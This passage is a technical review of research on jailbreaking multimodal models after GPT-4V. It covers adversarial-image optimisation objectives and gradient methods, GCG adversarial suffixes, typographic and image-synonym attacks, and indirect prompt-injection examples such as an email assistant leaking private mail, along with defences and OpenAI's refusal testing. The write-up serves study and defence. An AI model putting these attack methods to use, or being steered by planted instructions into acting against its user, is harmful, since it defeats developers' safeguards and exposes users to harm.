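# How research on multimodal jailbreaks developed after GPT-4V and voice assistants

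## How language models came to accept images and speech

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, audio or video as well as text. OpenAI announced one in March 2023, and within a year Google and Anthropic had released their own. All three companies already trained their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Many people were already trying to get around this training with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Images and speech gave them new ways to try. Much of the research that followed tests whether a model that refuses a typed request also refuses the same request when it is shown in an image or spoken.

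Most research on multimodal jailbreaks concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of the peer-reviewed literature, lists 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses. Of these, 58 involved images or video and only nine involved audio.

### The releases

OpenAI announced GPT-4 as a model with vision about six months before most of its customers could show it a picture.

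- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announced GPT-4, in words that Willison (2023) quoted that day, as "accepting image and text inputs, emitting text outputs". Customers got the text half. For images, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement, the company was working with a single partner. This was the Danish startup in OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers.
- September 2023: OpenAI opened image input to paying ChatGPT users, along with a first voice mode. It also published a system card (a developer's public account of a model's safety tests and safeguards) for GPT-4V, its name for GPT-4 with vision.
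- December 2023: Google announced Gemini, its first model family under that name, with image, audio and video input.
- March 2024: Anthropic released Claude 3, the first Claude models to accept images.
- May 2024: OpenAI released GPT-4o, a single model for text, images and audio, though users had to wait for the audio.
- July 2024: OpenAI began to offer Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken interface to GPT-4o, to a small group of subscribers. Most of the others got it in September.
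- October 2024: Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", in which Claude receives screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard commands. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent (a model that takes actions through software) for the web browser.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4's vision in 2022, according to its *GPTV System Card*, so the delay in releasing it had little to do with building it. *OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision still has flaws, paper reveals* (2023), a news story reposted by Lifeboat, attributed the delay to reported fears about abuse and privacy.

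### From pixels to tokens

OpenAI did not disclose how GPT-4 processes images, so researchers learned what they could from open VLMs, whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Two of these appeared in April 2023 and became standard test subjects. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, and *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model built to imitate what OpenAI had demonstrated.

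Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding. The model computes only on these lists, so it can also process a photograph if another program converts the photograph into lists of the same length.

LLaVA does this in two steps. A vision encoder comes first: a separate network, here OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from captioned pictures. It cuts the image into small squares and computes a list of features for each. Write X for the image and g for the encoder, and the features are Z = g(X). These lists have the wrong length for the language model, so LLaVA multiplies them by a matrix W, the projection layer:

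H = W · Z

Each list in H is now as long as a word embedding and is called a visual token. The language model, an open chatbot named Vicuna, processes the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence. An image can add many tokens to that sequence. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B, a much later open model, a blank square image 512 pixels wide becomes 256 visual tokens and one 1,536 pixels wide becomes 2,304.

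Liu and colleagues first trained only W, using 595,000 images with captions, while keeping the encoder and Vicuna frozen. They then trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of people discussing pictures with an assistant. A text-only GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and the coordinates of objects. The examples were divided into conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions, with no category for refusing harmful requests.

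MiniGPT-4 took even less compute to train. Zhu and colleagues froze everything except one linear layer, which they trained on about five million image-text pairs in ten hours on four graphics processors. A second round of training, on some 3,500 cleaned-up descriptions, took seven minutes. Their prompt template puts the visual tokens inside the user's turn, between opening and closing image markers, followed by the typed instruction. Later builders changed the connector but kept the general design. LLaVA-1.5, for example, has a two-layer network in place of the linear projection W, according to *StableLLaVA* (2023). These systems were language models with image input added, and any tendency to refuse requests came from the text-only chatbot they were built on.

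### Two ways to build a voice assistant

In a cascaded voice system, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, a language model answers the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. ChatGPT's voice mode of September 2023 worked this way. The language model receives only the words, without the tone of voice that could show whether "oh, great" was sarcastic.

A speech-native model processes audio directly, without first transcribing it. GPT-4o is the best-known early example. The design of a speech-native model resembles LLaVA's, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder. The encoder turns short slices of sound into lists of numbers, which the language model then processes. These numbers can preserve tone, accent, pauses, a second speaker and street noise.

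The two designs have different safety weaknesses. In a cascaded system, training against harmful typed requests also applies to the transcript, because it is text. The developer can then check the transcript with a moderation classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for prohibited content. But attackers can target the speech recogniser, which may transcribe something other than what a human listener hears. A speech-native model does not first convert speech to a transcript, so its refusals have to work on sound. Attackers can also target its encoder. Jain and colleagues note that encoders often inherit the weaknesses of the networks they come from, including audio classifiers that can be fooled by tiny changes to a waveform.

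### The vocabulary of attack

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests through fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower set of examples. A developer might train the model on many variations of a request for bomb-making instructions, each paired with a polite refusal, or have people rate answers and reward the model for the ones they prefer. OpenAI used the rating method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, on GPT-4V. Both methods give the model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but no separate code inside the model checks its answers.

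The earliest jailbreaks used conversation to get around a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes one from ChatGPT's early days, in which the user claimed to be a researcher on the harms of language models and asked for samples of what a model should never say.

An adversarial example is a different animal, and an older one. It is an input that someone has altered by optimisation so that a model behaves wrongly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, mention altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. For a jailbreak, the attacker looks for a change δ to the input X that makes forbidden output as likely as possible:

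maximise P(harmful output | X + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small, usually so that people won't notice it.

How an attacker solves that problem depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, as anyone who downloads LLaVA does, and can calculate which way to adjust each pixel. A black-box attack uses only inputs and outputs, which are all an ordinary ChatGPT customer has. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 were black-box, 16 were white-box, and the rest assumed partial or mixed access. A white-box attack transfers if it also works in a black-box setting, as when an image optimised on MiniGPT-4 also gets the forbidden answer from a commercial chatbot.

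The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden output. Zhang, Feng and colleagues send a model 100 harmful prompts and use an automatic classifier to count the harmful replies. The rate depends heavily on the judge. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, found researchers using human raters, keyword lists, other language models, a commercial toxicity scorer and various home-made measures. Keyword lists are the crudest. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever a chosen toxic word appeared in the reply, which included a case where Vicuna swore at the user, added that it was kidding and politely offered to help. They found fewer than ten such cases, but a different attack could easily produce more.

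The number of tries affects the reported success rate just as much. If an attack works 5% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it works at least once in twenty tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper could honestly report 5% per try or 64% over twenty tries.

### Why refusals learned from text may not cover pictures

The general explanation is that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. This is called "mismatched generalization", which *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) credits to Wei and colleagues. LLaVA, for example, learned to handle images but was not trained to refuse any.

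Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the gap between how safely three open VLMs responded to text and to images. They collected 20,531 unpleasant images (weapons, gore and pornography, but also alcohol and cigarettes), had another model caption each one, and asked the VLMs to describe either the image or the caption. For guns, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic reply 86.9% of the time with captions and 5.7% of the time with images. On captions the VLMs did about as well as the language models inside them, so adding vision had left the existing refusals intact, but those refusals did not extend to images. Some of the tasks, such as describing a photograph of a cigarette, are hardly jailbreaks, and the absolute numbers shouldn't carry much weight, but the gap is very large and appears in every category.

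Newer models have a smaller gap between their refusal rates for harmful requests in text and with a picture. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 972 requests, each available both as plain text and as a picture with text. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83% of the harmful ones in text and 57% with a picture. For Gemini-3-Flash the figures were 69% and 47%, and for the original LLaVA line 42% and under 1%. When the open models failed to refuse, over 90% of their replies on average at least partly addressed the harmful request, so it seems unlikely that the models simply misunderstood the picture versions.

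The same team then examined the hidden states of four open models, which are the lists of numbers a model computes from its input at each layer. The team found the direction in which the hidden states of refused text requests differ from those of harmless ones, then pushed the hidden states of 50 harmless picture-and-text inputs per model along that direction. The models refused between 68% and 92% of these inputs. Equally large pushes in the opposite direction or at right angles produced few refusals. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when a picture is present, but harmful picture inputs mostly fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests landed past the refusal threshold, compared with 43% of the picture versions. The experiment requires access to a model's weights, so for the two commercial models only the drop in refusals is established, and the cause is a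 guess by analogy with the open models.

Adding a picture sometimes strengthens refusals rather than weakening them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a blank white image to harmless questions that sound alarming, without changing the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o-mini's from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed. On harmful prompts, the blank image lowered attack success by 5 to 18 points. On the harmless questions, some open models showed no effect, and two refused less often with the image.

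These results conflict less than they appear to. When the image is blank, the whole request is still in the typed text, where refusal training applies, and some models also seem to have become more likely to refuse prompts with any attachment. In the *MMAligner* tests, part of the meaning was in the image, and a model that refuses more often when there is an attachment can still fail to detect what the attachment contains.

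### Who is attacking whom

So far the attacker has been the user, trying to extract a forbidden answer. Carlini and colleagues separate this case from one in which the user is honest and a third party is the attacker. In their example, an assistant reads and writes someone's email. A stranger sends a message containing instructions, and when the assistant processes it, it sends the user's private mail to the stranger. An attack in which a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads for an honest user is called indirect prompt injection.

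People disagree on how to use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". Willison objected in a blog note, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition has separate sections for direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. Mao and colleagues use "jailbreak" even for attacks on agents. In their example, a user tells a shopping agent to add 20 apples to the cart, but an attacker interferes and the agent adds 10 bananas.

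What an attack has to achieve depends on whether the attacker is the user or a third party. A user who attacks a chatbot can upload an image that looks like television static, because nobody else needs to be fooled, and can keep trying. A third party usually has to keep the honest user from noticing the attack and cannot choose what that user types. But the third party may not need a forbidden answer at all. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, which gives it no reason to refuse a request for ten bananas.

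## The first adversarial images against open models, 2023

In June 2023, before most of OpenAI's customers had access to image input, two research teams each found that an altered image could fairly easily get past the refusals of open models such as MiniGPT-4. Their papers started a line of white-box research that continues in 2026, sometimes on the same models.

### An image optimised on 66 sentences

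Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, began with 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general. They then searched for the image that would make a model most likely to produce those sentences:

x_adv = argmin over x̂ in B of Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ −log p(yᵢ | x̂)

- x̂ is a candidate image, and x_adv is the one the search ends up with.
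- B is the set of images the attacker allows, for example only those close to a given photograph.
- yᵢ is the i-th harmful sentence, and m is the number of sentences, here 66.
- p(yᵢ | x̂) is the probability that the model produces sentence yᵢ when it receives the image x̂.
- −log turns that probability into a penalty. With natural logarithms, a sentence with a probability of 50% costs 0.7, one with 1% costs 4.6, and one with a one-in-a-million chance costs 13.8.
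- Σ adds up the penalties for all the sentences, and argmin means "the candidate with the smallest total".

To find this image, Qi and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking image classifiers. A VLM uses only smooth arithmetic to get from the pixels to the probability of each word, so software can work backwards and calculate whether raising each colour value slightly would raise or lower the total penalty. That list of directions is the gradient. The algorithm moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, brings any value outside B back within it (the "projection"), and repeats. The team ran 5,000 rounds.

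In some runs, the researchers started from a photograph of a panda and limited the change in each colour value to 16, 32 or 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. In others, they started from random noise and set no limit on the changes.

The formula contains no request. The jailbreak comes afterwards, when the attacker submits the finished image with a typed request unrelated to the 66 sentences. It's not obvious why an image tuned on insults should help someone get instructions for arson. Qi and colleagues explain it by analogy with prompt tuning, in which engineers numerically adjust a model's input and leave its weights unchanged. Prompt tuning can change a model's behaviour about as much as fine-tuning does, and it can work from a small number of examples. Here the examples came from an unrestrained model, and the image seems to have pushed MiniGPT-4 towards behaving like one in general. This explanation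 is plausible, but their main tests measure only what the model writes, so they can't show whether this is what happens inside it.

### What happened to MiniGPT-4

Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, collected ten replies to each, and read the replies themselves. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the harmful content.

| Input paired with the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
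|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Altered image, limit 16 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Altered image, limit 32 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Altered image, limit 64 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Altered image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text, no image | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

Identity attacks rose from 26.2% to 78.5%, the largest gain in any row without a limit. This was also the least surprising gain, since the 66 sentences were mostly attacks of that kind. The results for violence and disinformation are more informative because the team had not optimised for either.

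The results in the table call for caution. MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests about violence when the picture was harmless. Some of the categories are also very small. The percentages in the last column are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests three instructions with ten replies each. If so, the apparent drop from 73.3% to 53.3% as the limit loosens is a difference of six replies.

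A larger automated test gave a similar result. The team paired the images with 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. According to Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's outputs were toxic in some way with an ordinary image and 67.2% with the most effective altered one. A second scorer, Detoxify, gave lower figures of 29.1% and 61.4%, but the increase was about 32 percentage points on both.

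In a revised version of the paper, Qi and colleagues added a LLaVA model built on Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained much more heavily to refuse. Its toxic share rose from only 9.2% to 52.3%. This is probably the paper's most important result, because weak refusal training can't explain it. Images built on one of the three models tested also raised toxicity on the other two.

### An attempt at repair

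Qi and colleagues also tested DiffPure as a defence against their own attack. It adds random noise to an incoming image, which should disrupt the carefully arranged pixel changes, and then uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a natural-looking picture. DiffPure needs no change to the VLM.

With purification, the image that had produced 67.2% toxic outputs produced between 29.9% and 39.3%, depending on the amount of noise, which is roughly the same as an ordinary image. The authors describe all their settings as effective, but in their own figures purification undid only part of the effect of the faintest alterations. They also warn that an attacker who knew about the defence could design around it. Someone who has downloaded the model can also run it without the purifier.

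### Why counting images proves little

For comparison, the team ran a text version of the attack. They replaced the 32 visual tokens that MiniGPT-4 computes from an image with 32 ordinary text tokens and optimised them on the same 66 sentences. The search took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, but the total penalty stayed higher than for the panda image with the tightest limit. The resulting text weakened some refusals, but the model complied with requests about violence less often than it did with no attack.

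A footnote in the paper compares the number of possible inputs for image and text attacks. An image for MiniGPT-4 is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. Each value has 256 possible levels, so there are 256^150,528 possible images, or roughly 10^362,507. If the same 32 positions that the image takes up are filled with words from a dictionary of 10,000, there are (10^4)^32 = 10^128 possible texts.

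The difference is huge, but it explains very little. The 10^128 possible texts already far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, usually put at around 10^80, so attackers had more texts than they could ever try. An attack's success depends on whether some of the possible inputs work and whether a search can find them, and the count doesn't show either.

The count also includes images whose differences hardly matter. Changing one colour value by one level makes a new image, but the model's answer almost certainly stays the same. Even the tightly limited panda attack allows up to 33 levels for each value, or around 10^228,579 images, all showing the same panda with different specks.

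Image attacks take less computation than text attacks, probably because pixels vary smoothly. If an attacker makes a pixel slightly redder, the probability of the harmful sentence changes slightly, and the gradient shows in which direction. Words can't be changed gradually, since there is nothing halfway between "stop" and "go". The gradient can still suggest which word to swap in, but it estimates the effect of a whole replacement from that of a tiny change, so the attacker has to run the model on many candidate swaps to see which ones help.

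### Perfect scores for images, failures for text

Carlini and colleagues found the same contrast, but they started with text attacks and wanted to know why these mostly failed.

Researchers gave two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, 30 tokens to make a chatbot say something toxic. Against Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. Either Vicuna's training had made it robust, or the attacks were too weak to show whether it was.

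The team built test cases with known solutions to distinguish between these explanations. GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama". But if the text before it ends in an opening bracket, as in "The first name [Barack", a closing bracket becomes a likely continuation. The team used brute force to search for cases like this, in which rare preceding text makes the model produce an unusual next token. They then tested whether the two methods could find any text with the same effect.

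Every puzzle had a solution, but ARCA found one in 11.1% of them and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The methods' failure against Vicuna was therefore not evidence that Vicuna was safe. The puzzles used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, but Carlini and colleagues reason that attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on a harder target.

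They had no such trouble with images. They used a simpler objective than Qi and colleagues, searching for the image that made the reply most likely to begin with a particular toxic phrase. A reply that begins this way tends to stay toxic. The attack worked in 100% of cases on LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4 and a third open system, LLaMA Adapter.

The 100% figure refers to replies that contained the chosen toxic phrase, which is far from a useful answer to a dangerous question. The team examined a few such questions by hand. A model that had refused to explain how to get away with murder gave an explanation when shown an adversarial image, but its advice was poor, which the team attributed to the model's lack of ability.

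They also measured how much each image had to change, as the Euclidean distance from the starting image. Attacks on LLaVA needed an average distortion of 0.86, compared with 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4 and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but by these averages the others needed only about 3 to 4.5 times as much distortion. The researchers did not know why LLaVA was more vulnerable. The language model alone can't explain it, because LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 both contain Vicuna.

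### The conjecture about better text attacks

Carlini and colleagues ended by conjecturing that a better method for optimising text might make a text-only chatbot produce harmful output too. Their first reason was that the image attacks had shown that some lists of numbers, fed to the language model in place of words, would defeat its training, so some sequences of words might do the same. The second was that existing search methods were missing solutions known to exist.

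Confirmation came about a month later, in July, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The method adds 20 tokens after a harmful request, leaving the request itself unchanged. It searches for a string that will make the model begin its reply by agreeing, with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", and then restating the request. In each round, GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for every position in the string, tests a random sample of these swaps by running the model, and keeps the best one.

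GCG closely resembles an older method called AutoPrompt. The main difference is that AutoPrompt first picks one position and considers only replacements there, while GCG considers all positions at once. This small change greatly improved the results. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna produce exact harmful sentences, GCG succeeded for 88% of them and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%. GBDA, one of the two methods that had failed for Carlini and colleagues, scored zero on both models.

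The team then optimised one string on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2-Chat, so the conjecture was right, at least for these models. The strings also worked on some commercial chatbots. Counting a request as a success if any of several strings worked, the rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5 but 2.1% for Claude 2.

Zou and colleagues describe a success as the model making a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which may take human judgement to decide. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which says it follows their procedure, used a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any reply without them as a success. It would therefore score a rambling, useless reply as a jailbreak if the reply contained none of those phrases.

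These results also change how much we can conclude from Qi and colleagues' comparison of text and image attacks. Their text attack used AutoPrompt, which GCG soon beat. But the search method can't fully explain the weaker results of the text attack, because in Zou and colleagues' tests even AutoPrompt succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna. The objectives also differed, since Zou and colleagues optimised for the model's agreement to a request, while Qi and colleagues optimised for 66 insults.

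The position of the optimised text probably mattered too. Qi and colleagues put theirs before the request, where the image would have been, while Zou and colleagues put theirs after it. When Carlini and colleagues compared the two positions on LLaMA, a chat model without safety training, ARCA's success rate was 2% with the optimised text before the question and 61% with it after. Qi and colleagues' text attack was therefore weak for several reasons, only one of which was that it used text.

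GCG is also the best answer to the argument from counting, because it succeeded with a better search in a far smaller space. By the same arithmetic, its 20 tokens allow about 10^80 texts, compared with 10^128 for the earlier text attack, which had done badly.

Images kept some advantages over text. An attacker can alter a picture too slightly for anyone to notice, whereas a changed word is visible. The strings that GCG produces are mostly gibberish, and Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that existing defences detect them easily. They add that adversarial attacks on language models have had limited practical impact despite all the research.

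### Other goals for an altered image

Not all of the early work was about refusals. In May 2023, a month before the papers on jailbreaks, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) altered images so that VLMs would describe something that wasn't there, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. In one example, BLIP-2 recognised a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado more or less correctly, but after the alteration it described a pencil drawing of a sports car.

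One team developed a way to make adversarial images without access to the target model's weights. The vision encoder in a vision-language model (VLM) is often a public model such as CLIP or a close relative of one. The team generated a picture of the content they wanted the VLM to recognize, ran it through a public encoder, and adjusted their own image until the encoder computed similar features for both. Then they submitted the adjusted image to other VLMs. In a second stage, they repeatedly queried the target with small random variations of the image and used its answers to estimate which changes helped.

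The researchers measured success by the similarity between the model's answer and the target description. For MiniGPT-4, the average score was 0.417 with untouched images, 0.522 after the first stage and 0.614 after the second. For LLaVA, the first stage raised the score only from 0.388 to 0.400, while the second, which used repeated queries, raised it to 0.542. The attack changed no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. The target descriptions were randomly chosen captions of everyday scenes, so these experiments show that outsiders can control what a VLM reports seeing, but not that they can make it say something forbidden.

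In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues also tried a more direct approach. Instead of imitating a picture of the sports car, they adjusted the image to match the words "sports car" in CLIP, which places images and captions in a common space. Oddly, this gave much higher scores on the public encoder itself but lower scores on every other model. They suspect overfitting, with the image exploiting quirks of one network that the others didn't have.

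*Jailbreak in pieces* (July 2023), by Shayegani and colleagues, describes compositional attacks, which split a harmful input between the image and the text so that neither part looks harmful by itself. A model that checks each part separately would then detect nothing harmful. In the attack by Qi and colleagues, by contrast, the typed request is openly harmful, and the image is meant to stop the model from refusing it.

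Bailey and colleagues widened the goal further in *Image Hijacks*, subtitled "Adversarial images can control generative models at runtime". The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024) lists it among the papers of a leading machine learning conference in 2024. Controlling a model with images would let an attacker jailbreak it, but also act against an honest user, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues also had in mind when they hid instructions in images and sounds.

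### Are continuous inputs a basic weakness?

Qi and colleagues believe that adding vision to a language model makes it harder to defend in principle, because images are continuous, while text is discrete. The argument for this is stronger than one based only on the number of possible images.

Each word in a language model's vocabulary has one fixed embedding. Zou and colleagues mention in passing, based on informal tests, that breaking a model would be relatively trivial if attackers could choose the numbers in an embedding freely, without matching a real word. Ordinary users of a text-only chatbot can't do this because they can only type words. But visual tokens don't have to match any word, so a company that adds image input to its chatbot gives every user an indirect way to feed in numbers that no typed message could produce.

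The history of image classifiers also supports the pessimists. By 2023, researchers had known about adversarial images for about ten years and still had no general remedy. Their best defence was adversarial training, which means attacking a model during training and teaching it the correct response. Zou and colleagues point out that hardly anyone uses such defences, because they take a lot of computation, make the model worse at its normal work, and cover only a narrow range of attacks. Qi and colleagues add two difficulties specific to chatbots. Many of the defences assume a fixed list of possible answers, such as "cat" or "dog", which a chatbot doesn't have. They also assume that the attacker makes only tiny changes to an image, but a user who wants to jailbreak a chatbot can upload pure static.

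Qi and colleagues describe their claim that images are easier to attack than text as an empirical observation without a theoretical guarantee. They add that better methods for optimising text might narrow the gap, as GCG then did. They also present their whole evaluation as a proof of concept, because no set of test questions covers everything a chatbot might say and there is no agreed standard for judging the replies by hand.

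The 2023 experiments also could not show how well defences would work, because nobody had trained MiniGPT-4 or the original LLaVA to resist altered images, or even to refuse harmful requests that came with a picture. The LLaVA model with Llama-2-Chat was a somewhat better test, because its language model had been through serious refusal training, but that training used only text.

Qi and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues used the model's weights to build all of their jailbreak images. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away, and then doesn't need an adversarial image. The attack is more useful when a company runs an open model as an online service, because an attacker can download the same model, build the image and upload it to the service. Qi and colleagues note that the image could then circulate on the internet, where people with no technical knowledge could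 use it.

The evidence from 2023 suggests that attackers who have an open model's weights can very probably use an image to get past its refusals, if the developer has taken no special precautions. The record with image classifiers is a good reason to worry that continuous input is a weakness no amount of training can fix, but it doesn't prove this.

### White-box attacks after 2023

Later attacks on open models mostly refined the same method. *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (2024), by Ying and colleagues, optimises the image to make the model agree to whatever the user asks, and also adjusts the text. The image objective is close to the one Zou and colleagues had used for text. Ying and colleagues argue that images tuned on particular harmful content tend to work only for related requests, so an image tuned on content about bombs would not help with a question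 about drugs. This is hard to reconcile with the Princeton results, in which an image tuned on insults also produced advice about crime. How broadly an image works may depend on the content and the model, but "universal" overstates what these images do.

Researchers at Florida International University returned to the problem in 2025. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, tested versions of BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 that both use Vicuna. The earlier attack sets a hard limit on how far each colour value can move. Theirs has no such limit and instead makes every change count against the image:

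total loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (x_adv,i − xᵢ)² + c · L_model

xᵢ is the i-th colour value of the original image, x_adv,i is its value in the altered image, and N is the number of values, so the first term is the average squared change. L_model is the model's penalty on the harmful sentences, much as in the 2023 formula, and c sets how much weight the attacker gives to harmful output relative to a clean-looking picture. The attacker searches for the image with the smallest total. The target list was again 66 derogatory sentences.

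On BLIP-2, the share of outputs that Perspective API scored as toxic rose from 33.7% with a clean image to 69.2% with an adversarial one. On MiniGPT-4, it rose from 28.0% to 66.4%. The older method, a projected gradient attack, reached 64.0% on BLIP-2 in the same experiment, so the newer method improved on it by only 5.2 percentage points.

Mia and Amini describe their altered images as imperceptible, but their own measurements don't really support this. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures, their image scored 0.474, worse than the 0.598 of the older attack with a limit of 16. On LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference where lower is better, it scored 0.628, nearly as bad as the 0.660 of the older attack with a limit of 32. So part of the extra toxicity may come from changing the picture more.

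The university's news service brought the study wider attention in June 2026. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, describes the changes as microscopic and presents the finding as a risk for small businesses that use AI agents. He also reports that in a separate test on traffic questions, an altered picture of a stoplight led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket.

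The warning about lightly protected open models is reasonable, but BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 both date from 2023, and a third of BLIP-2's outputs on this test were toxic before any attack. The result is also close to what Qi and colleagues had reported for InstructBLIP, a related model that also contains Vicuna, where the share of toxic outputs rose from 34.2% to 61.3%. It confirms that these old models are still easy to attack, which there was little reason to doubt, and is weak evidence about newer ones.

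NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates an attack on a more recent open model, Google's PaliGemma 2. The model receives a picture of a red traffic light and is asked whether to stop or go. The attacker can change only the picture. By the eighth of twenty optimisation steps, "go" had become more likely than "stop". With a different target, the same method made the model answer "eject", which the designer of a driving system would probably not have planned for.

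This is a wrong answer rather than a jailbreak, since no refusal was involved, but it shows that gradient-based attacks still work on a newer VLM. NVIDIA also tried confining the changes to a small square, like a sticker someone might put on a real traffic light. A slight shift in position could ruin these patches, and NVIDIA considers them unlikely to work as physical stickers without further effort.

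Research on defences has also continued. *AdPO* (2025) proposes making VLMs more robust against adversarial inputs through preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) proposes a new form of adversarial training.

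## Image input in ChatGPT and requests hidden in pictures

The attacks of mid-2023 needed a model's weights to calculate gradients, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4V's weights. But when paying ChatGPT users got image input that September, they could write out a forbidden request, take a screenshot and upload it. This is the simplest form of typographic attack, which puts the request into an image as readable text. OpenAI had expected this and prepared for it before the release.

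### What OpenAI tested before the release

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), dated 25 September, describes two ways of turning text tests into picture tests. In the first, staff converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. In the second, they took harmful requests from GPT-4's text evaluations and replaced up to two words in each with pictures, which the company called image synonyms. A photograph of a knife, for example, might stand for "kill". The incomplete sentence and the picture can each look harmless on their own.

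OpenAI also used image synonyms for training. It used GPT-4 to pick out the two most harmful short phrases in each text request, replaced them with images from the web, and had human reviewers remove the examples that no longer worked. It then added the rest to GPT-4V's refusal training.

Another safeguard operated outside the model. Text recognition software (OCR) extracted any words from an uploaded image, and a moderation classifier scored them as it would a typed message.

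The card reports two refusal rates. After the added training, the model on its own refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. The model combined with OpenAI's "refusal system" refused 100% of the screenshots, which the company presents as an internal target it had reached. The 100% figure doesn't show that the model alone would have refused every screenshot.

It is also unclear how hard the screenshot test was. OpenAI mentions converting known jailbreaks into screenshots, but describes the prompts behind the 100% figure as screenshots of a "text refusal dataset". If those prompts were plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, a perfect score is less remarkable. Both figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which used fixed prompts, whereas a determined user would revise a prompt after a refusal.

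Outside experts whom OpenAI invited to attack GPT-4V had already found that it usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures when given only their picture. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases and acknowledged that it had not covered them all.

The card also cites Qi and colleagues to support a warning that users could move part of a jailbreak's reasoning into an image. The citation is odd because the images that Qi and colleagues optimised contain no readable reasoning. An OCR tool would find no words in their altered panda. The screenshot test covers only images with readable text, so its 100% figure doesn't apply to the kind of attack in that paper.

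### Why a readable picture needs no gradients

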